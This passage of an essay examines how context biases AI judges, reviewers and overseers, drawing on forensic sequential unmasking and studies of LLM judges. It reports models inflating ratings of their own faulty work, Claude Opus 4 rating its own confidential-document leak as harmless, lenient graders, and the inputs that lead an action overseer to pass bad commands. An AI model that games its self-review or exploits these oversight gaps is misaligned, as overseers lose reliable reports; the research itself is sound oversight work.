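Here M is the set of retrieved notes, q is the question, and f is a language model's decision on whether to use note m (1 means yes). The answering model then sees only the notes in M′. With Qwen3-8B and five memory systems, the filter raised the benchmark score by an average of 29%. It also raised performance on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, by 3%.

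The revised version drops Self-ReCheck and tests five existing filters, and the results are less encouraging. The table covers the filter that helped GPT-4o-mini most with three of the four memory systems. This filter gives a model worked examples and has it reason about which notes are relevant to the question. Both scores in the table are out of 100, and a higher *OP-Bench* score means less misuse of memory. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 on *OP-Bench*.

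| Memory system | *OP-Bench*, unfiltered | *OP-Bench*, filtered | Recall, unfiltered | Recall, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 66.4 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| MemOS | 42.0 | 56.6 | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 53.6 |
| Plain retrieval | 56.0 | 57.5 | 48.7 | 44.3 |

The filter reversed about half of the drop in *OP-Bench* score caused by Mem0's notes, but only about 6% of the drop caused by plain retrieval. Recall fell for every system except Mem0, whose unfiltered score of 6.1 is so low that something probably went wrong with it. The filter also took 3.2 seconds on average, about as long as writing the answer.

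How well it worked depended on the kind of misuse. With Mem0, when the notes were on entirely unrelated subjects, the model's score rose from 48 to 89, close to the 100 it scored without memory. On questions containing a false claim that suited the user, its score rose only from 44 to 54, compared with 81 without memory. The filter that Pulipaka and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

The filter can keep irrelevant notes if it misinterprets the question. When a user asked which factors matter most for job satisfaction, the filter treated this as a question about that user's views and kept all four notes about the user's job. When another user asked for a fun way to spend an afternoon, it kept four notes about the user's dogs, and the answer was entirely about dogs, though some users might have liked that.

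These scores are approximate. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged these answers, and its scores correlated with people's at about 0.68. The prompt also instructed the model to act as the user's friend and include memories where relevant, so a more neutral prompt might have produced less misuse.

Sorting notes by subject deletes nothing, and it helped more consistently when software chose the subjects to fit each user's memories. Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting notes this way reduced leakage in all seven models they tested, by about 8% on average.

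### Memory limited to one project, and sessions without memory

Software can also exclude information according to where it came from, without judging its relevance. According to OpenAI, users can choose project-only memory when they create a ChatGPT project. Conversations in the project can then draw on each other but not on anything outside it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that outside conversations can't draw on the project either. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, each project in Claude has its own memory space and summary.

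These barriers would keep out a remark about delays that the user made while planning a holiday, but not the ten earlier rejections or the note about the payments code, since both came from the same project as the new change. They would also keep out useful information from elsewhere, such as a report from another project of a bug in a library that both projects use.

Users can go further by starting a session without memory. Anthropic says Claude's incognito chats neither use existing memory nor add to it. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. That option also excludes the user's custom instructions and plugins, and the user can't change the choice later. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and may contribute to future memories.

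Memory can also depend on where an agent runs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, shares memory with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud but uses none when it runs on the user's computer. The same request could therefore produce different judgments in the two places.

Removing one piece of information from these products can take several steps. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place, so the model could stop mentioning a user's impatience and still act on it. According to Anthropic, Claude has a separate switch for searching past chats, so a user who wants a judgment free of earlier context would need to check that setting as well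 as memory.

Users may also find it hard to confirm that the removal worked. ChatGPT may list the memories and files that contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even with personalisation off. A developer who builds an agent on a company's API can check more easily, because their own software can assemble each prompt and keep a copy.

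### What gets through and what is lost

| Method | What it removes | What can still get through | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore | Nothing | All of it | Nothing, though it may shift the answer |
| Blinded copy | Facts that the redactor deletes | Pronouns and other clues, or an override by the original model | Facts the redactor forgets to pass on, or even the question |
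| Codes for names | Names and the associations they trigger | Distinctive figures and style | True background knowledge and the meaning of some names |
| Relevance filter | Notes on other subjects | The user's opinions on the same subject | Some helpful notes |
| Project-only memory | Material from other projects | Earlier verdicts and summaries from the same project | Lessons learned elsewhere |
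| Session without memory | All saved memories | Anything the user types or attaches | All useful history |

None of these methods removes what a model learned in training, although replacing names with codes makes that knowledge harder to apply. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by starting a fresh session, adding only the source code and its specification, and replacing the authors' names.

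Deleting a fact often leaves traces of it in the surrounding words. Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios from an older dataset, in which a language model had written the versions for different races, genders and ages. When they removed the words for race, 91% of the sets of prompts that should then have been identical still differed. For example, the dataset described a 60-year-old white man applying to the military as "old" and a Hispanic woman of the same age as "young". Deleting only the race and gender would not have hidden that difference from a judge. Christian and Mazor therefore rebuilt the prompts from templates.

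Writing style can be a clue in the same way. A reviewer that can't see an author's name might still recognise the author from long comments or unusual variable names, especially if its memory contains earlier changes by that author. A model could rewrite the comments in a neutral style, but it couldn't safely rewrite the code, because the reviewer has to judge the code as it was written.

Summaries are harder to clean. A project summary might include the warning "payments changes need extra care" but omit the rejections behind it and the server that was down, so a search for "rejected" wouldn't find the warning. Similarly, the political summaries passed a toxicity filter but still spread hostility.

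### Who does the redacting

Whoever removes irrelevant information, such as a forensic case manager, has to read it first and so can't give a blinded opinion on the same case.

Christian and Mazor's results are good evidence for keeping redaction and judgment separate. A model with both the full scenario and a perfect redaction in context gave answers far from the blinded ones. The blinded answers are, by definition, those a fresh copy gives when it receives only the redaction, so the irrelevant facts can't affect them. The redactor and the judge can be the same model, provided they run in separate contexts and the redactor can't write to any memory that the judge reads.

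A redactor can also pass on a bias by choosing what to include. After reading the note about unsafe payments code, it might send the reviewer the report of a failed test but leave out the server log that explains the failure, without mentioning the note. Every fact the reviewer received would be true and relevant, but the selection would favour rejection.

A fixed list leaves less room for this. The developer could decide in advance that every review includes the code change, its specification and the complete test results, whatever the redactor thinks of the case. A simple program can assemble that package without passing on an opinion. But a program that only follows a list of items or replaces known names will miss clues in free text, such as a remark in the specification about who asked for the change. A language model is better at finding those, although Qwen's pronouns show how unreliable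 a small one can be. It therefore makes sense to use a program for everything with a fixed format and a model only for the remaining prose.

A developer can test the redaction by giving the redacted cases to another model and asking it to guess what was removed. Suppose half of 200 changes came from an author with a bad record. Random guesses would be right about 100 times. If the model is right 130 times, the redacted text still contains clues. The reviewer may not use them, so the developer should also change the hidden fact, redact the case again and check whether the verdict changes.

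## Revealing information in a fixed order

A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know about a suspect's confession but does need the suspect's fingerprint. Likewise, a code reviewer needs the specification and may need to know why an earlier version was rejected. Even necessary information can bias a judgment, because people who know what they are meant to find may start to see it in unclear evidence. Forensic science mainly addresses this through sequential unmasking, in which the examiner records a judgment of the raw evidence before receiving further information in a fixed order.

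### The Mayfield fingerprint

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI ran the print through databases covering more than 47 million people. On March 19, FBI examiners identified it as Brandon Mayfield's. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. He went free on May 20, the day after Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

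Before the database search, the first FBI examiner had marked four places on the print from the bag where a ridge ended and three where a ridge split in two. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed five of these seven features. He changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and he moved another ending to the next ridge. All five changes made his markings look more like Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that four of the five original markings had been correct.

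He also began to see new features. The number of similarities he charted rose from 10 to 15, and the extra five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. The examiner used Mayfield's print to decide what the print from the bag showed, then treated the result as evidence that Mayfield had left it.

Circular reasoning was only one cause of the error. Daoud's and Mayfield's fingerprints were unusually alike, with as many as ten roughly similar features, and a search of millions of prints is likely to find one that similar. A veteran examiner told the Office that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications while serving on a certification board, and that all but one had involved a computer search.

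Hiding Mayfield's background would not have prevented the first examiner's mistake. The examiner told the Office of the Inspector General that when he declared the match, he knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from, and the Office found no records that suggested otherwise. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), however, write in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that FBI examiners knew Mayfield was on a watch list. Mayfield's background may have mattered later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006), an examiner admitted that the laboratory might have rechecked the match more sceptically if his background had been different.

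The examiner said that when he compared prints, he routinely ignored the features he had marked for the search. He therefore never had to explain why his first reading had been wrong. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners document what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's. By 2011 the FBI had made this a rule, partly because of the Mayfield case, according to the Office's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

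### Unmasking DNA in stages

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a similar rule for DNA analysis. At each location a laboratory tests, a person has two genetic variants, called alleles, which may be the same. The analyst first decides which alleles are present in the crime-scene sample, how many people contributed to it and how likely the test is to have missed something. She then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.

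Next, a case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected to be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what that person's DNA explains and updates her list. She also calculates the share of the population that would fit what remains. She sees the suspects' profiles only after recording that figure.

The calculation has to come before the suspects because an analyst who already knows a suspect's profile can choose the reading that fits it. Suppose a faint peak at one location could be a real allele or noise, and each reading would include a different 10% of the population. If the analyst chooses a reading in advance, 10% of innocent people will fit. If she chooses after seeing the suspect, 20% will fit one reading or the other, but she will still report 10%. With the same ambiguity at five independent locations, an innocent person's chance of fitting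 all five rises from

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000  to  0.2⁵ = 1 in 3,125

and the jury hears the first figure.

The procedure is practical, because laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect when they search DNA databases. The need for it was less clear. In a published comment, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile shouldn't influence the analyst, but objected that nobody knew how often it did, so nobody could tell whether the new procedure helped. Krane and colleagues replied that expectations affect judgment in many fields and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune. Another commenter, Brent Ostrum, checked the studies cited in that reply and found that several had tested only students.

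### Limits on later changes

Under the 2008 version, examiners could change their first analysis as much as they liked after seeing the suspect's sample, provided that they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, has examiners record their confidence in the first analysis and restricts what they can change afterwards. They suggest three possible restrictions:

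- Cap the number of changes, or the proportion of the analysis that can change.
- Let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.
- Let examiners revise tentative judgments, but require a blind review by a colleague before they change a confident one, or forbid such changes altogether.

These rules would have had different effects in the Mayfield case. A cap of one or two changes would have blocked most of the examiner's reinterpretations. An additions-only rule would have protected his seven original markings, but he could still have added the five features that didn't exist. The effect of the confidence rule would have depended on his initial confidence, which he didn't record.

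Strict limits can also preserve mistakes. A suspect's print may draw the examiner's attention to a real feature she had overlooked, so a change made after seeing that print isn't necessarily circular. A colleague who hasn't seen the suspect's print can check whether the feature is there. The confidence rule seems the best of the three because it lets examiners correct doubtful readings and requires the extra check only for changes that are harder to justify.

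### Choosing the order

Many tasks involve more than one sample and one suspect. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version of the method for any forensic decision, including those in crime-scene investigation, where there may be nothing to compare. It puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. Biasing power is how strongly an item pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion, objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it, and relevance is how essential it is to the task.

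*Operation Makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2022) applies these criteria to identifying crash victims from their teeth. Asking a family "did the deceased have his upper right tooth extracted?" is strongly biasing because it suggests the answer. A photograph of the teeth is usually more objective than a chart that somebody filled in. Records of fillings and crowns are more relevant than a history of gum disease, so they should come earlier.

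To help laboratories use the method, Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet. The user enters a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any bias. High ratings mean that the information is more biasing, more subjective or less relevant, and should come later or not at all. These are some of the ratings the paper suggests:

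| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The examiner needs the suspect's sample, but it is almost as biasing as the confession, so the examiner sees it only after analyzing the crime-scene sample. For database rankings, the paper suggests that a colleague run the search and shuffle the candidates before the examiner sees them. The examiner can look at the rankings after reaching a decision, but has to document and justify any change to that decision.

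The worksheet has no formula for combining the three ratings, and its designers don't specify what score should rule an item out. Experts may therefore order the same items differently. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about alleged abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the police interview first, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. The researchers favoured the recording because it is more objective, but some respondents thought the child's visible emotions might bias them. The criteria don't determine which concern should take priority.

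### Tests with people

Few studies have directly tested whether revealing information in a fixed order improves judgments. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), the clearest test, found no benefit. The researchers asked 308 people, most with no experience of such work, to assess a fictional man's risk of reoffending after a prison sentence for rape. Participants filled in a standard risk scale, and the researchers then told them the correct result, below-average risk. Finally, participants said how closely their own assessment would follow that result.

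One group saw only the facts that the scale required. A second group also saw irrelevant details before using the scale, and a third saw those details after using it and learning the result. The irrelevant details made people depart further from the scale's result, and showing them later didn't reduce this effect. The data were about 23 times more probable if the details had an effect than if they had none. They were 6.45 times more probable if the delay made no difference than if it reduced the bias.

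Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded method excludes irrelevant information instead of delaying it. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders usually have to read the whole file and have little guidance on what is relevant. Oberlader and Verschuere accept that the experiment tested only one part of the method. Participants didn't have to document or justify changes, and real experts might behave differently.

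The experiment also couldn't show whether a blind start protects the first result, because the researchers gave everyone the correct score. It showed only that a blind start didn't protect the final opinion. Anyone using the method should therefore report both the first judgment and the last.

An examiner who commits to an early verdict by recording it may give later evidence too little weight. Otgaar and colleagues describe a study in which mock jurors' final verdicts tended to match the tentative ones they had given earlier. Jurors whose opinions never changed would also produce that pattern. But *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, by Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, treats biases that come from making a judgment, rather than from only observing information, as a known problem.

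### A version for AI agents

The following design adapts the method for an agent that reviews code. It is a proposal, not a tested procedure.

1. State the question and sort the available information. Leave out whatever is task-irrelevant, and order the rest by biasing power, objectivity and relevance.
2. Start a fresh context with only the instructions and the raw evidence. Ask the agent for its findings, its verdict and its confidence in each.
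3. Save the answer where the agent can't edit it, along with the exact text the agent read.
4. Reveal the next item, and keep the raw evidence in the context window.
5. Ask for updated findings and an updated verdict. Log every change with the item that prompted it, the reason, and the part of the evidence that supports it.
6. If the agent reverses a confident finding, ask a copy in a fresh context to check that point against the evidence, without telling it either answer.
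7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each remaining item, then report the first verdict, the final verdict and the log.

Suppose a change makes a program resend a payment request when the first attempt times out. The reviewer first sees the code, its specification and the test results. The developer holds back a comment on an earlier version of the change and the payment company's documentation, which describes repeated requests as safe and might discourage the reviewer from checking them. The developer leaves out the note that the user dislikes delays.

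| Stage | New information | Findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Customers may pay twice (60% confident); amounts are rounded correctly (95%) | Reject |
| 2 | The company ignores repeated requests with the same ID | The code reuses the ID, so customers won't pay twice | Approve |
| 3 | An earlier reviewer wrote "amounts are rounded wrongly" | Amounts are rounded wrongly | Reject |

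The change at stage 2 is well supported, because the reviewer can point to the documentation and to the line of code that reuses the ID. At stage 3, the reviewer reverses a finding it had held with 95% confidence and can't point to anything in the code. This resembles the Mayfield examiner's mistake, since the reviewer has been told what to find and now sees it. The software gives a fresh copy the code and the specification and asks whether the rounding is correct. If the copy says yes, the log shows that the final rejection was based on a comment about older code. A record of the verdicts alone would show two rejections but not their different reasons.

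The developer can also give a new copy of the agent the evidence and the items revealed so far at each stage, so that no copy can anchor on an earlier verdict. A program then compares the copies' answers, with several runs per stage to account for random variation between runs.

After many reviews, a developer can also use the log to learn which items are worth revealing. Suppose the developer tests the procedure on 200 changes with known faults, and earlier reviewers' comments reverse 30 verdicts, 8 from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong. Revealing the comments therefore results in 14 fewer correct verdicts. The developer could then leave the comments out, or tell the reviewer which part of the code to recheck without saying what the earlier reviewer found there.

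### Why the raw evidence has to stay

Step 4 keeps the raw evidence available because a saved record is a poor replacement for it. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 choose the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons from three datasets. Each model judged every pair in both orders under four procedures, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

In the standard procedure, the judge read both answers and picked a winner. In the structured procedure, it also had to list criteria and evidence in the same call, with the answers in view. With an evidence lock, one call recorded the evidence without picking a winner, and a second call chose using only that record. With a pointwise lock, two separate calls each assessed one answer, and a third call compared the assessments.

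| Procedure | Agreement with people: Claude | Agreement with people: GPT-5 | Verdict changed with answer order: Claude | Verdict changed with answer order: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

Compared with the structured procedure, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5. It also made the verdict depend more on which answer came first. The structured procedure also involved writing down evidence and performed about as well as the standard one, so that step wasn't the problem. The evidence lock's record probably left something out or framed it badly, and the second call couldn't go back to check. With Claude, the evidence lock also used more than three times as many output tokens as the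 standard procedure.

These results are evidence against deciding from a record alone, but not against sequencing itself, because a fingerprint examiner who has documented a print still has it when the suspect's print arrives. Singh's experiment also revealed nothing new between the calls, so it couldn't test whether an early record protects a judge from biasing information. It also barred the first call from choosing a winner, whereas sequential unmasking requires a first judgment.

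Singh notes that the evidence lock added a call, froze the record, separated the stages and removed the answers all at once. A further condition that gave the second call both the record and the original answers would show whether removing the answers caused the loss. The study also measured agreement with people's preferences, which can differ from correctness. Still, Singh's advice that a record should assist the final judge rather than replace the sources fits the proposal for agents.

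### Blind and informed ratings

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, compared how judges rated the same answer with and without seeing other agents' opinions. They took 500 questions from each of three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. An agent answered each question, read what six simulated peers thought and answered again. The peers were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without the peers' opinions (blind) and once with them (informed).

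The researchers modelled the score behind each informed rating as

μ = α(θ − β) + γd

where θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The value of d is 1 if all the peers were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong. A blind rating leaves out the last term, so γ measures how the peers' opinions shift the judge.

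On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, γ was +0.637 for Mistral-7B. Seeing six correct peers therefore multiplied its odds of giving any particular rating or higher by e^0.637, or about 1.9, and seeing six wrong ones divided those odds by 1.9. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini moved the opposite way, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly moved. An average across these judges could hide the effect, so a developer has to test the judge they plan to use. All six are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

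Even when the four smaller judges rated answers blind, without seeing their peers' opinions, they agreed poorly, with an agreement score of 0.235 out of 1. On average, they gave 3.91 to answers known to be correct and 2.32 to answers known to be wrong. When they could also see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. This test was easy because the known correct answers came from the same answer key the judges could see, but it shows why a judge should eventually receive relevant reference material.

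Guerra and colleagues suggest that future judges rate an answer blind first, then report whether the extra context changes the rating. They haven't tested this sequence. Their experiment compared separate blind and informed ratings, so it can't show whether rating blind first would make the informed rating more accurate.

The agents that wrote the answers answered alone before reading their peers' opinions, but those opinions still influenced them. A separate classifier estimated the probability that an agent's second answer supported a particular wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, this averaged 14.2% when the agents simply answered again, 32.6% after six peers had endorsed the claim, and 9.0% after six peers had given the correct answer. The agents didn't have to justify their changes, and no group saw the peers' opinions before giving a first answer. Adding such a group would show whether answering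 first gives any protection, and requiring reasons in half the runs would show whether logging the reasons for changes helps.

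## What human and automated overseers should see

The cheapest way to oversee an AI agent is to have it review its own work. When a coding agent finishes a change, a developer can ask it in the same conversation whether the change is correct, without paying for another model to read the project. But the agent then rates the change in the same context window where it wrote it, which makes the rating less reliable.

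### Models that rate their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models score the same actions under different conditions. In the first, the user presented the action in a fresh context and asked for a score. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a score. In the third, the model wrote the action and scored it in a single reply. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

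One of the tests used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. A model wrote a patch (a small code change) for each bug, and the project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's scores separated working patches from faulty ones with a statistic called AUROC:

AUROC = P(r_good > r_bad) + ½ P(r_good = r_bad)

Here r_good is the score of a randomly chosen working patch and r_bad is the score of a randomly chosen faulty one. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that guesses gets 0.5. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

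| Where GPT-5 saw its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| In its own earlier message | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the reply it was writing | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

GPT-5 raised its scores more for its own faulty patches than for its working ones, so a developer can't correct for the bias by moving the pass mark. That would have worked if GPT-5 had added one point to the score of every patch it wrote, because the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99.

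GPT-5 could recognise the faults, since it did so in a fresh context. The layout of the conversation alone can't explain the result either, because Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in conversations that presented them as Sonnet's own. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the work. Telling a model in a fresh context who had written a patch made little difference, typically within half a point out of ten. Moving the patch to a fresh context therefore helps a developer much more than deleting the words "you wrote this".

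Developers who test a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches by other models or people may measure something like Sonnet's 0.99 and then get 0.89 in use. The test needs to include the agent's own work, placed where the agent will see it in practice.

Some individual ratings changed drastically. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Such changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

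The tests were short and simple, so they don't show how large the bias is after hours of work. The results for text that the models hadn't written are also inconsistent. Khullar and colleagues write that models usually judged an essay less harmful when it appeared to be their own, but in their ranking of average shifts, seven of the ten models were harsher on such essays.

### A grader with its own context window

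In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running AI agents, the developer supplies a rubric of criteria for the finished work, and the service creates a separate grader to apply it. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader has its own context window so that the main agent's choices don't influence it. The grader reports which criteria the work fails, and the agent revises the work. By default, this cycle runs at most three times. The feature is still in beta.

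In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe one run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader used the same model and tools as the writer. It could read the brief and the rubric but not the writer's reasoning. It opened every cited web page to look for the quoted words.

The grader rejected the first draft partly because it cited a news article for a charging company's losses. The second draft cited a press release that the company had filed on the American securities regulator's website, but the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed. A writer that remembered finding the figure on the regulator's site might have thought the second draft was good enough. The service also creates a new grader for each round, so no grader can anchor on an earlier verdict.

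The results of Khullar and colleagues support this design, since GPT-5 was also best at judging its own patches in a fresh context. There is less direct evidence. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. But the feature combines a detailed rubric, a grader and several chances to revise, and any of these could have produced the gain. The announcement doesn't compare this grader with one that had the same rubric and number of revisions but could also read the writer's conversation, so it doesn't show how much the separate context contributed.

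A grader working in a separate context can still be too lenient. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders given a vague rubric usually fail by approving everything. If the rubric only requires that the brief cover a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on that topic and approve it without opening a source. An engineer at Anthropic who built a similar evaluator for software saw early versions identify real faults but then produce reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer revised the prompt several times before finding the grading reasonable. Even so, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work. The engineer's observations come from one developer's experience, not a controlled experiment.

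### The cost of showing a judge too little

The grader in that run could open the sources, but many automated judges see only the user's question and the answer. They therefore miss errors that can be found only by checking the sources.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain the cost. A judge given only this reply approved it three times out of three, since it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge was also given the passages, it cited one that listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

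The researchers then tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents their scores were almost the same.

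These judges lacked information they needed for their task, like a code reviewer without the specification. Their results are therefore not evidence against withholding a confession from a fingerprint examiner, who doesn't need it to compare prints.

Poor judgments do more harm when an agent acts on them. Kumar and colleagues took 1,080 answers that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, had written to prompts with requirements such as a word limit or a set format. The models revised their answers after different kinds of feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash or a program. A program then counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the new answers met.

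| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

The original answers met 84% of the requirements. When the models revised in response to complaints from the judge that saw only the answer, they fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When they revised without complaints, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The complaints therefore didn't help the models find more faults, and often led them to undo something that was already right.

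The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points in a more realistic test, where the judge was shown the user's request but not the detailed requirements. This can happen when the requirements are in a developer's standing instructions. The harm also recurred when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the feedback. However, feedback isn't always the main cause of harm. On arithmetic problems, merely telling a model to revise lowered its accuracy from 88% to 69%, while complaints from a judge that wasn't shown the problem lowered it only to 85%.

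A judge may need only a small part of the source. When it saw the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Developers could select passages this way to keep irrelevant material from an overseer, if the selection is good. When the judge saw an unrelated source of similar length to the true one, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it saw no source.

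Some material that seems helpful can also mislead. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered it to 0.618, because the judge began to reject accurate sentences that the human summary left out. The reference answer helped on questions with only one right answer. Code review is usually more like summarising, since there are many good ways to fix a bug, so a reviewer given one reference solution might reject a different solution that works.

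Even the user's question made a judge reject more correct answers on one test. With no source, the judge flagged 54% of them as wrong when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The question may have led the judge to think of its own answer and mark anything else as wrong, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

The researchers, from the company Hosho, wrote down numerical predictions before most of the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions tested met their targets, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. The measurements are therefore more useful than the theory, and developers should repeat them on their own task.

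### Judges that make too little use of context

A judge given relevant information might not use it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges of whether a user's request was safe.

One set of 194 requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024 that would not have been in many of the models' training data. Adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Adding an explanation written for another request made no notable difference.

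That second result is evidence against the idea that any irrelevant text will contaminate a judgment. But the evidence is limited, because a definition of another slang word doesn't favour either verdict, whereas a confession or a colleague's decision does. An average score can also stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

The judges had more trouble with rules that conflicted with their training, and relied on the training instead. Alloula and colleagues gave them altered safety policies, including one that treated any mention of sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They adapted more than twice as well when the researchers kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1"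 and "2". Most judges also made no mistakes when applying a made-up rule that banned only ball sports, so they could follow a new definition when it didn't conflict with their training.

This resistance to the prompt may sometimes be desirable, since a developer may not want a safety judge to approve requests about self-harm just because the prompt allows them. But a newspaper or hospital that writes its own policy could get verdicts that reflect the model maker's policy instead.

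Developers therefore need to run paired comparisons with relevant context as well as irrelevant context. Suppose that adding the note "the user dislikes delays" changes a reviewer's verdict on only 2 of 100 code changes. The developer then adds the fact that several parts of the program run the code at once, which should change the verdict on 30 of them, but the reviewer changes only 10. The first test alone would have made a reviewer that ignores most of its context look well shielded.

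### Overseers that approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to check an agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this overseer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not tool results. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a bad command as safe.

Anthropic tried other combinations on a set of risky actions from real sessions. Adding the explanations and the tool results together made the overseer worse, though it is unclear which of them was responsible. When the overseer saw only commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things the user had clearly asked for. The user's request is task-relevant because whether deleting a folder is dangerous or routine depends on whether somebody asked for it. Anthropic gives no figures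 for these comparisons.

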